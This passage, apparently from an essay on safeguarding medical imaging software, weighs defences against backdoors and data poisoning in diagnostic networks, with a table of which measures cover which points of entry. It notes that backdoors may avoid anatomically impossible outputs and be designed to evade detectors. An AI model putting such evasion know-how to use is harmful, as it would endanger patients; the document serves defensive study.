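An automatic rule would probably accept the shorter line, because 13 cm is a plausible width for a heart, so the protection depends on someone looking at the lines. The network that finds the landmarks can also have a backdoor, which need not produce anatomically impossible results. Abtahi and colleagues are therefore too optimistic if they expect anatomical limits to expose poisoning in general.

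Many diagnoses also don't reduce to a few measurements. Early pneumonia or a faint lung tumour may appear as a subtle change in texture, and using a simpler model that misses more of these cases would harm patients every day to prevent a rare attack. Makers could still use simple models where they perform about as well as complex ones, especially in software that reports without a radiologist.

### Which points of entry the proposals cover

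In the table, "partly" means that a proposal would catch or hinder some attacks.

| Proposal | Training data | Pretrained model or outside training | Insider at the maker | Update or retraining | Replaced file or running system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records and AIBOMs | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Signing data and model files | Only changes after signing | Only changes after signing | Partly, if two people must sign | Only changes after signing | Yes for files, partly for the running system |
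| Testing by the maker | Partly | Partly | Little | Partly, if repeated | No |
| Independent laboratory | Partly, with the full data | Partly, less without the supplier's data | Partly | Partly, if repeated | No |
| Routine cleansing | Partly | Partly | Little | Partly, if repeated | No |
| Comparing models | Partly | Partly, unless they share the pretrained model | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Checks on incoming scans | Some triggers | Some triggers | Some triggers | Some triggers | Some triggers, if the checks run separately |
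| Rollback | No | No | No | Yes, once someone notices | Yes for files, once someone notices |
| Safety case | Organises evidence | Organises evidence | Organises evidence | Organises evidence | Organises evidence |
| Simpler models | Partly, if someone checks the steps | Partly, if someone checks the steps | Partly, if someone checks the steps | Partly, if someone checks the steps | Partly, if someone checks the steps |

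Four measures leave the fewest gaps when combined: signed records and model files, an independent examination of every retrained version, comparison with a separately built model, and a rehearsed way to roll back the software or switch it off. This would be expensive, so regulators could start with software that reports on scans without a radiologist or decides how many radiologists read a scan.

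This combination of checks is weakest against a backdoor in a pretrained model whose supplier can't or won't provide the training data. Every check could fail if the attacker designed the backdoor to evade the laboratory's detectors and the comparison model came from the same source or missed the same disease. The patient would then depend on a clinician who read the scan without relying on the software.
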